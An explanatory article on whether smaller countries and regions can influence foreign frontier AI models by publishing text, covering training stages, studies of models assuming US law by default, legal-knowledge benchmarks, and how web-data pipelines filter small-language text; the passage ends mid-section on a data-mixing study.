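# Can smaller jurisdictions shape the values of foreign AI models by publishing data?

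## What does it mean to shape a model that a foreign company builds?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models. The most capable general models at a given time, called frontier models, come from a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, and people use them in nearly every country. Governments of some smaller countries and regions have begun to publish large collections of text, or corpora, so that foreign models will learn from them. They want, at a minimum, models that handle their language well. Some also hope the models will learn about their law and customs, and perhaps reflect some of their outlook.

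### Knowing the law, picking the country, taking a side

A woman who rents a flat in Tallinn, Estonia, might ask a chatbot three questions. How much notice must her landlord give before ending the lease? Does she have to help pay for her father's care, now that he can no longer live alone? Should the law let doctors help a dying patient end his life?

A model may answer the lease question badly for two reasons. It may lack knowledge (the facts a model can state) of the Estonian rule, because its training contained little text on Estonian tenancy law. Or it may have learned the rule but answered for another country, because she never mentioned Estonia. A model's jurisdictional default is the country whose rules it assumes when the user names none. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) gives the example of a user who types only "unemployment insurance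 and its coverage". A careful model replies with a question about which country the user means, or describes the schemes of several. A model with a strong default explains the US scheme without flagging that assumption, as models often do with questions in English, even though the user may live in Germany. The user cannot rely on such an answer, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

The question about her father is partly legal, since some countries oblige adult children to support a parent and others do not. But a chatbot will usually also give advice. It may encourage her to protect her own savings and time, or treat caring for a parent as her duty. The law is even less help on assisted dying, because a statute settles what doctors may do but not what they ought to do. Here the answer depends on model values, meaning what a model's answers and choices consistently favour, as opposed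 to the facts it can state. The term implies nothing about whether a model has convictions.

A government can get one of these without the others. A model could recite Estonia's Law of Obligations Act by section number, apply it unprompted to anyone who writes in Estonian, and still give family advice that reflects Californian attitudes. Estonian AI entrepreneur Indrek Seppo worries about this in his own country. Without access to Estonia's cultural heritage, he says in Estonian World's *Estonia's AI gamble*, "our children may speak Estonian with AI, but with an American mindset." Politicians tend to treat the three as one. When Sweden announced plans for a Swedish-language model in February 2026, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson said of language models that "they also carry history, culture, traditions, values", according to The Star's *Sweden to develop home-grown AI model in Swedish* (2026).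 Whether a model that learns a language also learns its speakers' values needs to be tested rather than assumed.

### How developers make a model, and where outsiders can reach it

Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the result of the previous one. Few companies describe all their stages, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the training of six models from the raw text onwards.

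**Pretraining** comes first and takes most of the computing power. The developer gathers a vast corpus and splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar and also facts, because knowing that Tallinn is the capital of Estonia helps it predict the next word of a sentence about Tallinn. The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Much of the team's pretraining material was synthetic, meaning that other models had produced it.

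The developer decides which sources go into the training text and what share of it each source makes up, called its mixing ratio. The K2 Team set its ratios by predicting which mix would score best on benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to measure and compare models. With this method, a collection of Faroese court rulings gets a larger share only if it helps the model answer the benchmark questions.

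Even so, outsiders can reach pretraining more easily than any other part of training, because so much of its text comes from the public web. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the minimum it should contain. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and pages collected by the company's own crawler, GPTBot. It includes legal and government resources and "region-specific portals" among the most relevant kinds of site. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, adds datasets from the sharing platforms GitHub and Hugging Face, and lists Basque and Breton among the languages the company deliberately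 included. Both companies instruct their crawlers to respect paywalls and password protection. A government can therefore make its statutes, judgments and schoolbooks available to developers by putting them on open web pages or in a dataset that anyone can download, though developers may still choose not to train on them.

Developers remove duplicates from the data they collect and filter it for quality, but they do not publish lists of what they keep. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those that used Common Crawl had not said which version. A ministry cannot tell from these summaries whether its pages went into a given model.

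Like governments, anyone who writes on the web can add to the text that models are trained on. *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) describes enthusiasts who for years filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia with gibberish from poor translation tools. Developers have few other texts in Greenlandic.

**Midtraining** continues the same prediction training on a smaller, more selective dataset. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens at this stage, with more long documents, reasoning, coding and examples of a model following instructions. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), developers need to raise the share of languages that have little text to build multilingual skill, and they can do this during midtraining. A clean, well-documented national corpus might be a candidate, but the company has to choose it.

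Some of the documents a model is trained on come from its developer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used language models to write documents about the character it wants Claude to have, and fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The company then trained on these in much the same way as on ordinary web pages.

At this stage the model only continues text. Given a question about a lease, it might produce five more, because web pages often list several questions in a row. **Post-training** turns it into an assistant with chosen behaviour, and two of the main methods are relevant here.

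Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example prompts, each paired with the answer the model should give. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write one such set of examples. Claude invented situations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, drafted a reply to each, and then rewrote the reply to fit Anthropic's statement of intended values as closely as possible. OpenAI reports that it and its vendors create training data, some of it with experienced professionals who supply examples of real office work.

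Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) explains that the usual aim is to increase the log-probability the model gives to the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The pairs need not concern values. The K2 Team, for example, used some to stop its smaller models from repeating themselves in loops. But if the preferred answer in pairs about ageing parents always put the adult child's independence first, the pairs would push the model towards that view, even if nobody had written it down as a rule. Anthropic (2026) states in its system card for Claude Fable 5 that it engages workers through data platforms for tasks that include selecting preferred answers. Developers also train models on tasks that a program scores, and reinforce the attempts that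 succeed.

OpenAI and Anthropic each base these choices on a written description of how the model should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone on OpenAI's staff can propose changes, that a group drawn from several departments approves them, and that the company takes public feedback into account. OpenAI also concedes that greater intelligence will not tell a model which ethical trade-offs to make, so people have to decide. Anthropic's counterpart is a long statement of the values it intends for its models. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". A foreign government can comment on either text but has no vote on it. It also cannot add material to post-training just by publishing it online, because the developer would have to adopt the material or invite the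 government to take part.

**Retrieval** happens after training, while the chatbot is answering. The chatbot looks up documents, for example by web search, and adds what it finds to the model's input alongside the user's question. Developers can also put text in the input. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces a notice about US export controls from Anthropic's standing instructions to Claude Opus 5. The events it describes happened after the model's training data ended, so the notice was the model's only source of information about them.

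Search can bring an outsider's text into a chatbot's answers faster than any other route. Once a search engine has indexed a ministry's page on notice periods, a chatbot can draw on it without anyone training a new model. But the page doesn't change the model's parameters, so it doesn't help people whose chatbot does not search. The model's default jurisdiction also matters, because if the model treats the Tallinn tenant's question as one about Texas, it will search for and find Texan law.

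### Small jurisdictions with and without a language of their own

A smaller jurisdiction here means a self-governing community that relies on frontier models it cannot build, and whose texts make up a very small share of those models' training data. Estonia and Iceland are states of this kind. Scotland, Quebec and the Basque Country are regions with their own law, their own language or both. The term also covers Indigenous nations, such as the Navajo Nation, which has its own courts inside the United States, and the Sámi, who elect parliaments in Norway, Sweden and Finland. Taiwan counts as small despite its some 23 million inhabitants, because most of them write the same language as more than a billion people across the strait.

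That last point divides these jurisdictions more sharply than population does. If a jurisdiction has its own language, the language is a clue to which country a question is about. A question in Icelandic about parental leave is almost certainly about Iceland, and most text in Icelandic on the subject describes Icelandic rules. But there may be too little text for a model to learn either the language or the law properly.

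Portugal has the opposite problem. Models have plenty of Portuguese to learn from, but Brazil has about twenty times as many people, and a question in Portuguese about dismissal or inheritance could concern either country. A model's fluent Portuguese may hide that it is applying Brazilian rules. Austria has a similar problem with Germany, and New Zealand with all the larger English-speaking countries. These jurisdictions need to make their texts recognisably their own, and publishing more text will not do that. Portugal is funding its own model, AMALIA, with a particular focus on European Portuguese. The OECD's catalogue of national AI policies puts the investment at €5.5 million. Taiwan's digital ministry chose to assemble a database of open government data, policy reports and official publications for AI training, according to Focus Taiwan's *'Sovereign AI language database' due before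 year-end*.

Many places belong to both groups. Wales has Welsh, but most people there will ask their questions in English. Estonia has many Russian-speaking residents, and the language of their questions suggests the wrong country. Wang and Suresh observe the same of immigrants and international students, who often write in the language they find easiest rather than the language of the rules they live under. Kayser-Bril writes that one language can no longer be equated with one country.

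It is also not always clear who may speak for a language. The Spanish government's billion-euro language plan covers Basque, Galician, Valencian and Catalan, and Kayser-Bril suspects that it is partly meant to outdo independence-minded regional governments. Some communities may not want to supply text at all. A project to build a model fluent in Romani has raised fears that the police could use the model to eavesdrop on Roma people.

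### Publishing, building and negotiating

A government has three ways to change what a chatbot tells its residents. The simplest is **publishing data**, which means releasing text for any developer to use, preferably under a licence that allows training. Estonia chose this after concluding that it could not build a competitor to the global models and should instead get them to learn the Estonian context, according to IES (2026), a Polish institute for the study of Central Europe. Publishing data does not oblige companies to use it. After its press release suggested a finished deal with the US company Meta, the Estonian ministry changed the title to state only that Meta was interested, according to an editor's note in ERR News' *Estonia gives Meta access to 4 billion words*.

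A government can also back a **national model**, a language model that institutions in a country or region build or adapt for its own use, usually marketed as "sovereign". *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of making one. Some teams train from scratch, which lets them choose the data at every stage. Others start from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and train further, such as Meta's Llama, and inherit most of the choices its developer made in pretraining. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, few of the smaller companies selling sovereign AI mean something fully domestic, and most of their products are built on foreign foundations. Either approach gives residents another model to use but doesn't change the foreign frontier models.

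**Negotiating** means asking a developer directly for changes to its data, its model's behaviour or its product. In return, a government may be able to offer access to its market, a public contract, or archives that crawlers cannot reach. Publishing those archives first can weaken the government's position, because OpenAI states in its training summary that it does not pursue partnerships solely for access to publicly available data. OpenAI's programme for governments offers a version of ChatGPT adapted to a country's language and culture, along with help building data centres. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) reports a pilot for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula. OpenAI allows the language and tone of these versions to vary by country, but not the substance or balance of the facts.

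## How well do leading models know and apply smaller countries' law and customs?

Before a government pays to publish data, it needs to know what is wrong with the answers its residents get now. The tenant in Tallinn can't tell whether a model lacks the relevant knowledge or has assumed the wrong jurisdiction. Researchers can separate the two by naming the country in the question. If the answer is then right, the model had the knowledge but did not use it, and if it is still wrong, the knowledge is probably missing.

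### What models know when the country is clear

One of the most detailed recent tests concerns Colombia, whose law is easy to confuse with that of its Spanish-speaking neighbours. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 1,042 questions to 15 models without web access. Law students and the project's lawyers wrote the questions, and specialists reviewed them. On multiple-choice questions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5% and the weakest 57.7%. When the models had to write out an answer, none scored above 0.45 out of 1.

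The 0.45 score comes from comparing each answer with an expert's, so it is not the percentage of answers that were right. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct, and the rest were either the wrong provision or did not exist. Readers without legal training would struggle to notice these errors, because the answers stayed on topic even when they were wrong. The written answers are a better guide than the multiple-choice results to what residents get, because someone asking about a lease has no list of four options to give the model.

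These scores alone do not show that Colombians get worse answers than Americans, since the questions might be hard. A fairer comparison sets the same problem in different places. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) took 100 everyday legal problems from Reddit and removed any clue to the location. It then asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google which law applied in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and two lawyers looked up the provisions. In one case, a defendant in Sydney was thinking of fleeing before the final court date. A model cited a section of a New South Wales sentencing act and said it let the court issue an arrest warrant. The section is actually about offenders who contest the revocation of a parole or correction order.

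The rate of false legal information differed significantly between the three cities, although all three are large and have laws written in English. The models are from late 2024, so the rates themselves are probably out of date. Curran and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the gaps are wider for places whose languages have less text.

Islamic law guides nearly two billion Muslims, but some of its authoritative texts are hard to find online in machine-readable form, which makes it a useful stand-in for legal traditions with little text on the web. For *IslamicLegalBench*, Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) drew 718 test items from 38 legal texts written over about 1,200 years. The texts belong to seven schools of jurisprudence, which can give different valid rulings on the same question. The researchers favoured texts that are less common on the web, to reduce the chance that models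 had memorised them.

Of nine models that answered without looking anything up, GPT-5 did best, with 68% of its answers correct, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, did worst, with 31%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented the least, but 19% of its answers still included fabricated or false content. The models did much better at explaining law than at stating it exactly. GPT-5 could explain the reason behind a ruling about 80% of the time, but no model passed 56% when listing the conditions a text sets for a contract, or 47% when saying whether an author cites another jurist, and whom. The models rarely admitted ignorance, and none declined to answer more than 4% of the time.

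Elmahjub and colleagues also asked models 51 questions that each contained a deliberate mistake. One asked for the eight things that the jurist Abu Hanifa required the parties to specify in a *salam* contract, in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later. The source text lists only six, but Llama 4 Maverick supplied eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted only 4 of the 51 false premises, whereas GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accepted 44. A user who half-remembers a rule may therefore become more confident in the mistake after asking a weaker model.

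The team then added worked examples to the prompt, each with a question and its correct answer. Such examples often help when a model has the knowledge but misinterprets the request, but they made little difference here. The largest gain was about four percentage points, for the weakest model, and four of the nine models got slightly worse. On average, the models also accepted more false premises when given the examples. Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that the models lack the texts and that developers should train on large Islamic legal collections. That fits the results, though the study did not test whether such training works.

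Models show a similar gap in their knowledge of customs. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, questioned models in English and in Igbo, a language of south-eastern Nigeria. Most models had poor cultural knowledge even in English, and it was not significantly worse in Igbo. Switching to Igbo mainly reduced the quality of their language and their ability to use it appropriately. Teaching these models better Igbo would therefore not be enough to teach them Igbo customs.

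Most small jurisdictions have no measurements like these. *LLM Agents in Law*, a 2026 survey, notes that legal benchmarks cover a narrow range of legal systems. Manrique and colleagues report that only 6 of 41 legal benchmarks published between 2018 and 2026 covered Latin America, and all were Brazilian. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) covers grammar, vocabulary, summarising and knowledge, but it is not a test of Estonian law.

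A few smaller jurisdictions have legal tests for models. *LEXam* (2025) includes about 1,600 university exam questions on Swiss law, almost all in German. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) combines questions on Taiwanese statutes with 14,325 criminal judgments whose outcomes a model has to predict. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) uses decisions from official court registries. It includes Lithuania but leaves out Latvia because the Latvian registry does not record the outcome and subject of each case in separate fields. So the way a country publishes its judgments can determine whether researchers can test models on them.

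No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to test customary or Indigenous law on its own. The closest is MizanQA, which has about 1,700 multiple-choice questions from Moroccan legal exams. Elmahjub and colleagues describe it as mixing Islamic, civil and customary law. Nobody has published a measurement of how well a chatbot handles the law of the Navajo Nation or the customs of the Sámi.

### Which country models assume

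Knowing many countries' rules does not help a model that applies the wrong country's. Wang and Suresh cite a Canadian business magazine's report that accountants spent the 2026 tax season correcting AI-written guidance that applied US tax rules to Canadians.

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) measures this habit with LocQA, a test of 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "When does the fiscal year start?" Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and recorded the right answers for 49 locales, 2,156 answers in total. A locale is a country paired with a language, so Canada counts once for English and once for French. The researchers gave the questions alone to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another model judged which of the recorded answers each response contained, and human reviewers agreed with 92%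 of a sample of 80 judgements.

The team wanted to know how often US answers appear in languages other than English. It could not simply count them, because some local answers are the same as the American one. LocQA gives the drinking age as 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, for example, so a model that answers 21 in Indonesian may just be right. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore subtract the rate at which local answers happen to match the US answer:

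US bias = (share of responses that contain the US answer) − (share of local answers that equal the US answer)

Averaged over all models, the US answer appeared in 50% of responses, while only 26% of local answers matched the US answer. The difference, 0.24, is the US bias. It ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

The score of 0.24 counts any response that includes the US answer, even if it also includes the right one, so it isn't the share of responses that gave American facts in place of local ones. For example, a reply in Spanish that gives 112 as the emergency number for Spain and 911 for Mexico is correct, but it counts because 911 is also the US number. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one without being asked. In another 8.7%, several countries' answers were possible and the model preferred the one that matched the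 US. The responses most likely to mislead, those that replaced the local answer entirely, made up only 6.5%. In one of these, a model answered a question in French about when the constitution was signed with the date of the US Constitution.

LocQA's results by subject give little reason to think that models are less biased towards the US on legal questions. The US bias for questions labelled "law" was only 0.05, but there were just three of them, on jaywalking, paid holidays and pepper spray. Questions about the drinking age, parental leave and turning right at a red light also concern law, but they were labelled "state and country", where the bias was 0.30.

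Models also favour some countries over others with the same language. For each locale, Mor-Lan and colleagues compared how often its answers appeared with how often they would appear if the model treated all locales alike. In Spanish, the models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In English, answers for New Zealand, Australia and South Africa appeared less often than they would under equal treatment. The same was true in French for Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

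Population explains about two-fifths of this variation. On the fitted line, a country with ten times as many speakers scores 0.19 higher. Brazil has about twenty times as many speakers as Portugal, so its predicted score is about 0.25 higher, a moderate difference. The Congo's low score, despite its large French-speaking population, suggests that wealth or the amount of text online matters too. LocQA did not measure either, so its results cannot show how much publishing would help Portugal.

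The team also compared base models, which only continue text, with instruction-tuned versions, which have gone through post-training. It gave both the same three solved examples, on neutral facts such as 2 + 2 = 4, to show the base models the format. In every model family, the tuned version had the stronger US bias. It also listed more answers per question, and US bias increased most in the models whose lists grew most (a correlation of 0.95). Post-training seems to have taught these models to cover several countries, usually including the United States. The tuned models also tended to spread their answers more evenly among countries with the same language. So post-training may increase Honduras's share of answers relative to Mexico's, while adding US answers alongside both.

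### What happens when a model must choose

Wang and Suresh examined the same habit in questions about public services, rights and taxes. They wrote 60 short prompts that name no country, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", in English and in Chinese. They tested four models from US developers and three from Chinese developers. Each model answered every prompt once with no added instruction, once with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and once with an instruction to give only one answer. An annotator labelled each of the 2,520 responses by the country whose rules it used.

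When told to give one answer, the models used US rules in 74.5% of replies to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts. The table shows how much this instruction changed the results.

| Developers | Prompt language | Instruction | US rules | Chinese rules | Another single jurisdiction | Several, or none in particular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | English | None | 29% | 0% | 1% | 70% |
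| US | English | One answer only | 70% | 1% | 21% | 8% |
| US | Chinese | None | 1% | 43% | 0% | 56% |
| US | Chinese | One answer only | 0% | 59% | 1% | 40% |
| Chinese | English | None | 16% | 8% | 2% | 74% |
| Chinese | English | One answer only | 81% | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| Chinese | Chinese | None | 1% | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| Chinese | Chinese | One answer only | 6% | 46% | 1% | 47% |

The language of the prompt mattered far more than the developer's nationality. Chinese models that had to give one answer in English chose US rules even more often than American models did. A country that builds its own model therefore cannot assume it will apply that country's law to questions in English.

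Without the instruction, most English answers compared countries or stayed general, which is safer for a New Zealander than a confident account of American law. But such answers may be useless to someone who needs to know a deadline, and a business that tells its chatbot to be brief and decisive could cause it to give American law instead. Someone in Singapore who asks in Chinese fares badly with or without the instruction, because the models almost never chose a single jurisdiction other than China. It is less clear how someone in Taiwan would fare, because the Chinese prompts used simplified characters and Taiwan uses traditional ones, which might be enough to indicate where the user is.

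The audit covers only two languages, and one annotator labelled all the responses. A second annotator relabelled 150 of them and agreed on 83%. Real users write longer questions and often mention a city or an agency, so the audit probably overstates how often models have no clue to the country. Wang and Suresh do not claim to know the cause. The training text, the feedback used in post-training and hidden instructions from the developer could contribute.

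Both studies find that models seldom replace the local answer with the American one when the question is not in English. LocQA finds many US answers in other languages, while Wang and Suresh find almost no US rules in replies to Chinese prompts, but much of this difference comes from how they count. LocQA counts a list that includes the United States as containing a US answer, whereas Wang and Suresh put lists in a separate category. The risk of the local answer being replaced is greater for small English-speaking countries, because asking in English leads models towards US answers.

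### The same facts under different laws

*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,149 questions about the law of China, California and Germany, built from 385 sets of facts and covering 55 legal issues. For example, if a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, Chinese law may require a guardian to ratify the contract, California law may let the minor cancel it, and German law may require a parent's consent.

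When the question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right conclusion at least 98% of the time. They did equally well when choosing the correct combination of three conclusions from a list. The hardest task was to match each jurisdiction to its conclusion from a common pool. Claude Opus 4.8 got all three right in 86.9% of cases, compared with 43.7% for GPT-5.6 and 40.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can recognise a correct legal rule and still attach it to the wrong country.

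Confusion between countries may not explain the whole drop. Yang and colleagues kept only questions on which three models, including close predecessors of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed about the answer and its legal source. This filter removed questions that were hard for those models, which helps explain the near-perfect scores on the easier tasks. It also makes the low scores on the matching task surprising, since the predecessors must have matched those conclusions correctly. GPT-5.6 placed each country correctly only 47% to 51% of the time, barely more often than it got all three right. A model that swapped two countries would still have placed the third correctly, so some of its failures may come from the format of the task.

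The citation scores are a more reliable warning. Even when the question named one jurisdiction, the three models scored between 46 and 61 out of 100 for citing the right legal sources. This is similar to the Colombian result, although China, California and Germany have far more legal text than any small state. Smaller models also had trouble with the conclusions. Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 95% of the questions about China correctly but only 57% of those about Germany. A model of that size is unlikely to do better on Estonian or Icelandic law than on German law.

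### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

LocQA directly tests whether models' wrong answers come from missing local knowledge or a failure to apply it. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their questions with the country stated, for example "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" The stronger models then answered more than 70% correctly, so they had much of the knowledge missing from their original answers. Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues named this difference in performance the "explicit-implicit localization gap" in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025). They also tested which cues might elicit local knowledge, from a city's name to a single word such as "baguette".

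Models still gave some US answers when told the country. Among the stronger models, the more accurate ones gave the US answer in a larger share of their remaining mistakes. Mor-Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias persists as models improve. But the more accurate models also make fewer mistakes, so their users may still see fewer US answers overall.

For well-known facts such as currencies, emergency numbers and public holidays, the main problem is that models have the knowledge but don't use it. The same is probably true of the broad outlines of tax or employment law in countries such as Canada and Australia. However, the models seem to lack knowledge of the exact provisions of Colombian law, the conditions listed in an Islamic legal text and the customs of the Igbo. They failed on these even though the question made the subject clear, and worked examples did not help in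 the Islamic test.

A government can help fill gaps in a model's knowledge by publishing text, provided that developers train on it or chatbots find it when they search. If a model knows a country's law or customs but doesn't apply them, the chatbot needs to handle the question differently. Users can name their country, and a company can pass their location to the model. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask which country the user means, or state at the start which country its answer covers. Publishing more text might also change which country a model assumes by default, if that assumption comes from pretraining, where English legal terms often appear alongside American institutions. No study described above tests that.

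For Iceland, which has its own language, the larger problem is probably that models don't know enough about local law and customs. New Zealand and Austria share their languages with larger countries, and the larger problem there is probably that models don't apply what they know. A setting that tells the chatbot where the user lives could improve answers in those two countries sooner than a new corpus would.

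### Newer models and web search

Newer models seem to know more law. Manrique and colleagues cite a 2024 assessment in which no model was accurate enough on Colombian law for practical use. By October 2026, the best model answered nine in ten of their multiple-choice questions correctly, although the two tests used different questions. Weak written answers and false citations are still problems.

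Defaults show less sign of progress. In LocQA, larger models had a stronger US bias than smaller ones, both before and after instruction tuning. But developers' choices make a difference. Across all three instructions, Gemini 3 Flash used US rules in 54% of its answers to Wang and Suresh's English prompts, while GPT-5.4 did so in 25%. Neither study includes models as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so current models' defaults may differ.

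Web search should help most with missing knowledge, since a chatbot can read a statute it never saw in training. The Colombian and Islamic tests deliberately measured models without it. Elmahjub and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation of commercial research tools for US law, which look up documents before they answer. GPT-4 on its own was accurate 49% of the time and gave false information 43% of the time. For the best tool, Lexis+ AI, those figures were 65% and 17%. But a Westlaw tool was accurate only 42% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without access to documents.

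Yang and colleagues tried a simpler kind of retrieval in CrossLex. Their program identified the jurisdiction, found relevant laws by matching keywords and gave them to the model. This helped models choose the correct answer in some settings, but it barely raised the combined score, which requires both a correct answer and the right sources. Training small models on CrossLex questions with their answers and citations raised that score substantially, but those examples took much more work to prepare than a plain collection of statutes.

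None of these tests let a model search the live web for a small state's law. The US research tools draw on professional legal databases, while a chatbot answering a tenant in Tallinn depends on ordinary web search. An Estonian ministry could measure the effect of search by asking a chatbot the same tenancy questions with search on and off, first without naming Estonia and then naming it.

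## How much published text does a model need before it learns from it?

Text that a government publishes in a small language can be lost at several stages before training, and what remains may be too small a share of the training data to have any effect.

### From a court's website to the training data

Suppose an Estonian court posts a ruling about how much notice a landlord must give. Developers of frontier models say too little about their methods for anyone to follow the ruling into a model, but some makers of public datasets document each step. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, turned 96 snapshots of Common Crawl into a free dataset covering more than 1,000 languages. Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Fine PT-PT Web*, processed pages that Portugal's national web archive, Arquivo.pt, saved between 1997 and 2024. They counted the documents left after each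 step:

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw archive | 5.39 billion |
| Removing Brazilian and adult web addresses | 3.44 billion |
| Extracting the text | 1.65 billion |
| Checking language and quality | 731 million |
| Removing duplicates within each collection | 148 million |
| Scoring quality with a model, then removing duplicates across collections | 24.6 million |

Only about one document in 220 reached the final corpus of 41 billion tokens. Much of this loss was harmless because the archive had saved the same pages many times.

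A crawler first has to find the ruling and have permission to copy it. Arquivo.pt's crawler follows robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. A ministry that uses this file to keep bots off its servers also keeps its text out of the archive. The format matters too. The FineWeb2 team extracted text from ordinary web pages, but courts often publish rulings as PDFs. Some developers can extract text from PDFs as well. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, describes using one model to read PDF-like documents and another to clean up the extracted text, which yielded trillions of tokens.

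Developers also download datasets that others have prepared. According to *Motif 3* (2026), about 70% of that model's 12.5-trillion-token corpus came from Nemotron, a family of datasets from the US chipmaker Nvidia. If a widely used dataset leaves out the ruling, the ruling may be missing from the training data of every model that relies on that dataset.

The FineWeb2 pipeline does not check each page's licence. Vinagre and colleagues say they followed copyright and licensing restrictions, and Arquivo.pt waits a year before releasing a page to avoid drawing readers away from its publisher. If a government offers its corpus as a single download, states the licence clearly and has the right to grant it, a developer has only one licence to check.

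Next, a program guesses the language of each document, gives the guess a confidence score, and removes documents that score below a minimum. Penedo and colleagues set this minimum separately for each language, because a small language with a close relative tends to get lower scores. For Swahili, the minimum that produced the best model still removed almost 65% of the candidate text. If the program has no label for a language, it discards text in that language or labels it as another language.

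Mistakes in the other direction can be worse. When even a tiny share of the text in a large language is mislabeled as a small one, it adds a great deal of foreign text to the small language's corpus. Penedo and colleagues found that such text sometimes makes up more than 90% of the data. They removed many of these documents by checking for words that are common in the small language and rare elsewhere. Even so, their final dataset lists 506 million words of Middle High German, almost as many as it lists for Welsh. Middle High German died out around 1500, so most of that text is presumably mislabeled.

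Language identification helps Portugal less than Estonia, because FineWeb2 puts European and Brazilian Portuguese in a single category. Vinagre and colleagues removed pages with web addresses ending in .br, but one program that distinguishes the two varieties still labelled 14% of the final corpus as Brazilian, and another labelled 17%.

Quality filters then apply simple rules to remove documents with too much repetition, too many bullet points or too many lines that end without punctuation. The Portuguese filters keep or discard whole documents, so a page of good prose can fail because of the menus around it. When Vinagre and colleagues deleted very short and repeated lines before filtering a 2015 collection of news and government pages, 19% more documents survived (10.94 million, up from 9.19 million). A table of fees or a statute laid out as a numbered list could fail the same rules. *DeepSeek-V4*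 (2026), on a Chinese developer's open-weight models, describes a filter against templated and automatically generated pages, which might also remove standard-form court notices. A government can avoid some of these losses by publishing plain, continuous text without the clutter of a web page.

Removing duplicates took out 80% of the remaining Portuguese documents. In Somali, *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) found that 17% of the documents in one existing dataset were exact copies. Removing a copy usually does no harm, but the method that both FineWeb2 and the Portuguese team used also groups similar documents and keeps only one from each group. Two versions of a statute that differ only in the length of a notice period may count as duplicates. By default, the software that the Portuguese team built on chooses which document to keep at random, so it could keep the repealed version instead of the current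 one.

Repetition can also help a model learn. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates only within each crawl, because models trained on the resulting data scored higher on tests of knowledge. Pages that appeared in several crawls were more likely to contain relevant facts. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all crawls but recorded how many copies each document had. They then repeated documents up to ten times, giving more repeats to those whose original number of copies tended to indicate good quality.

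The last step is weighting, in which the developer can make the ruling count for more or leave it out altogether.

### The threshold below which almost nothing sticks

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Tsinghua University in which the amount a model learned from a corpus could rise sharply, rather than gradually, as the corpus grew. The researchers wrote biographies of hundreds of thousands of invented people, giving each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study and an employer. A model could learn these facts only from the biographies. The researchers wrote each fact in several wordings, mixed the biographies with ordinary web text and trained models on the mixture. They then gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it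 completed the sentence correctly.

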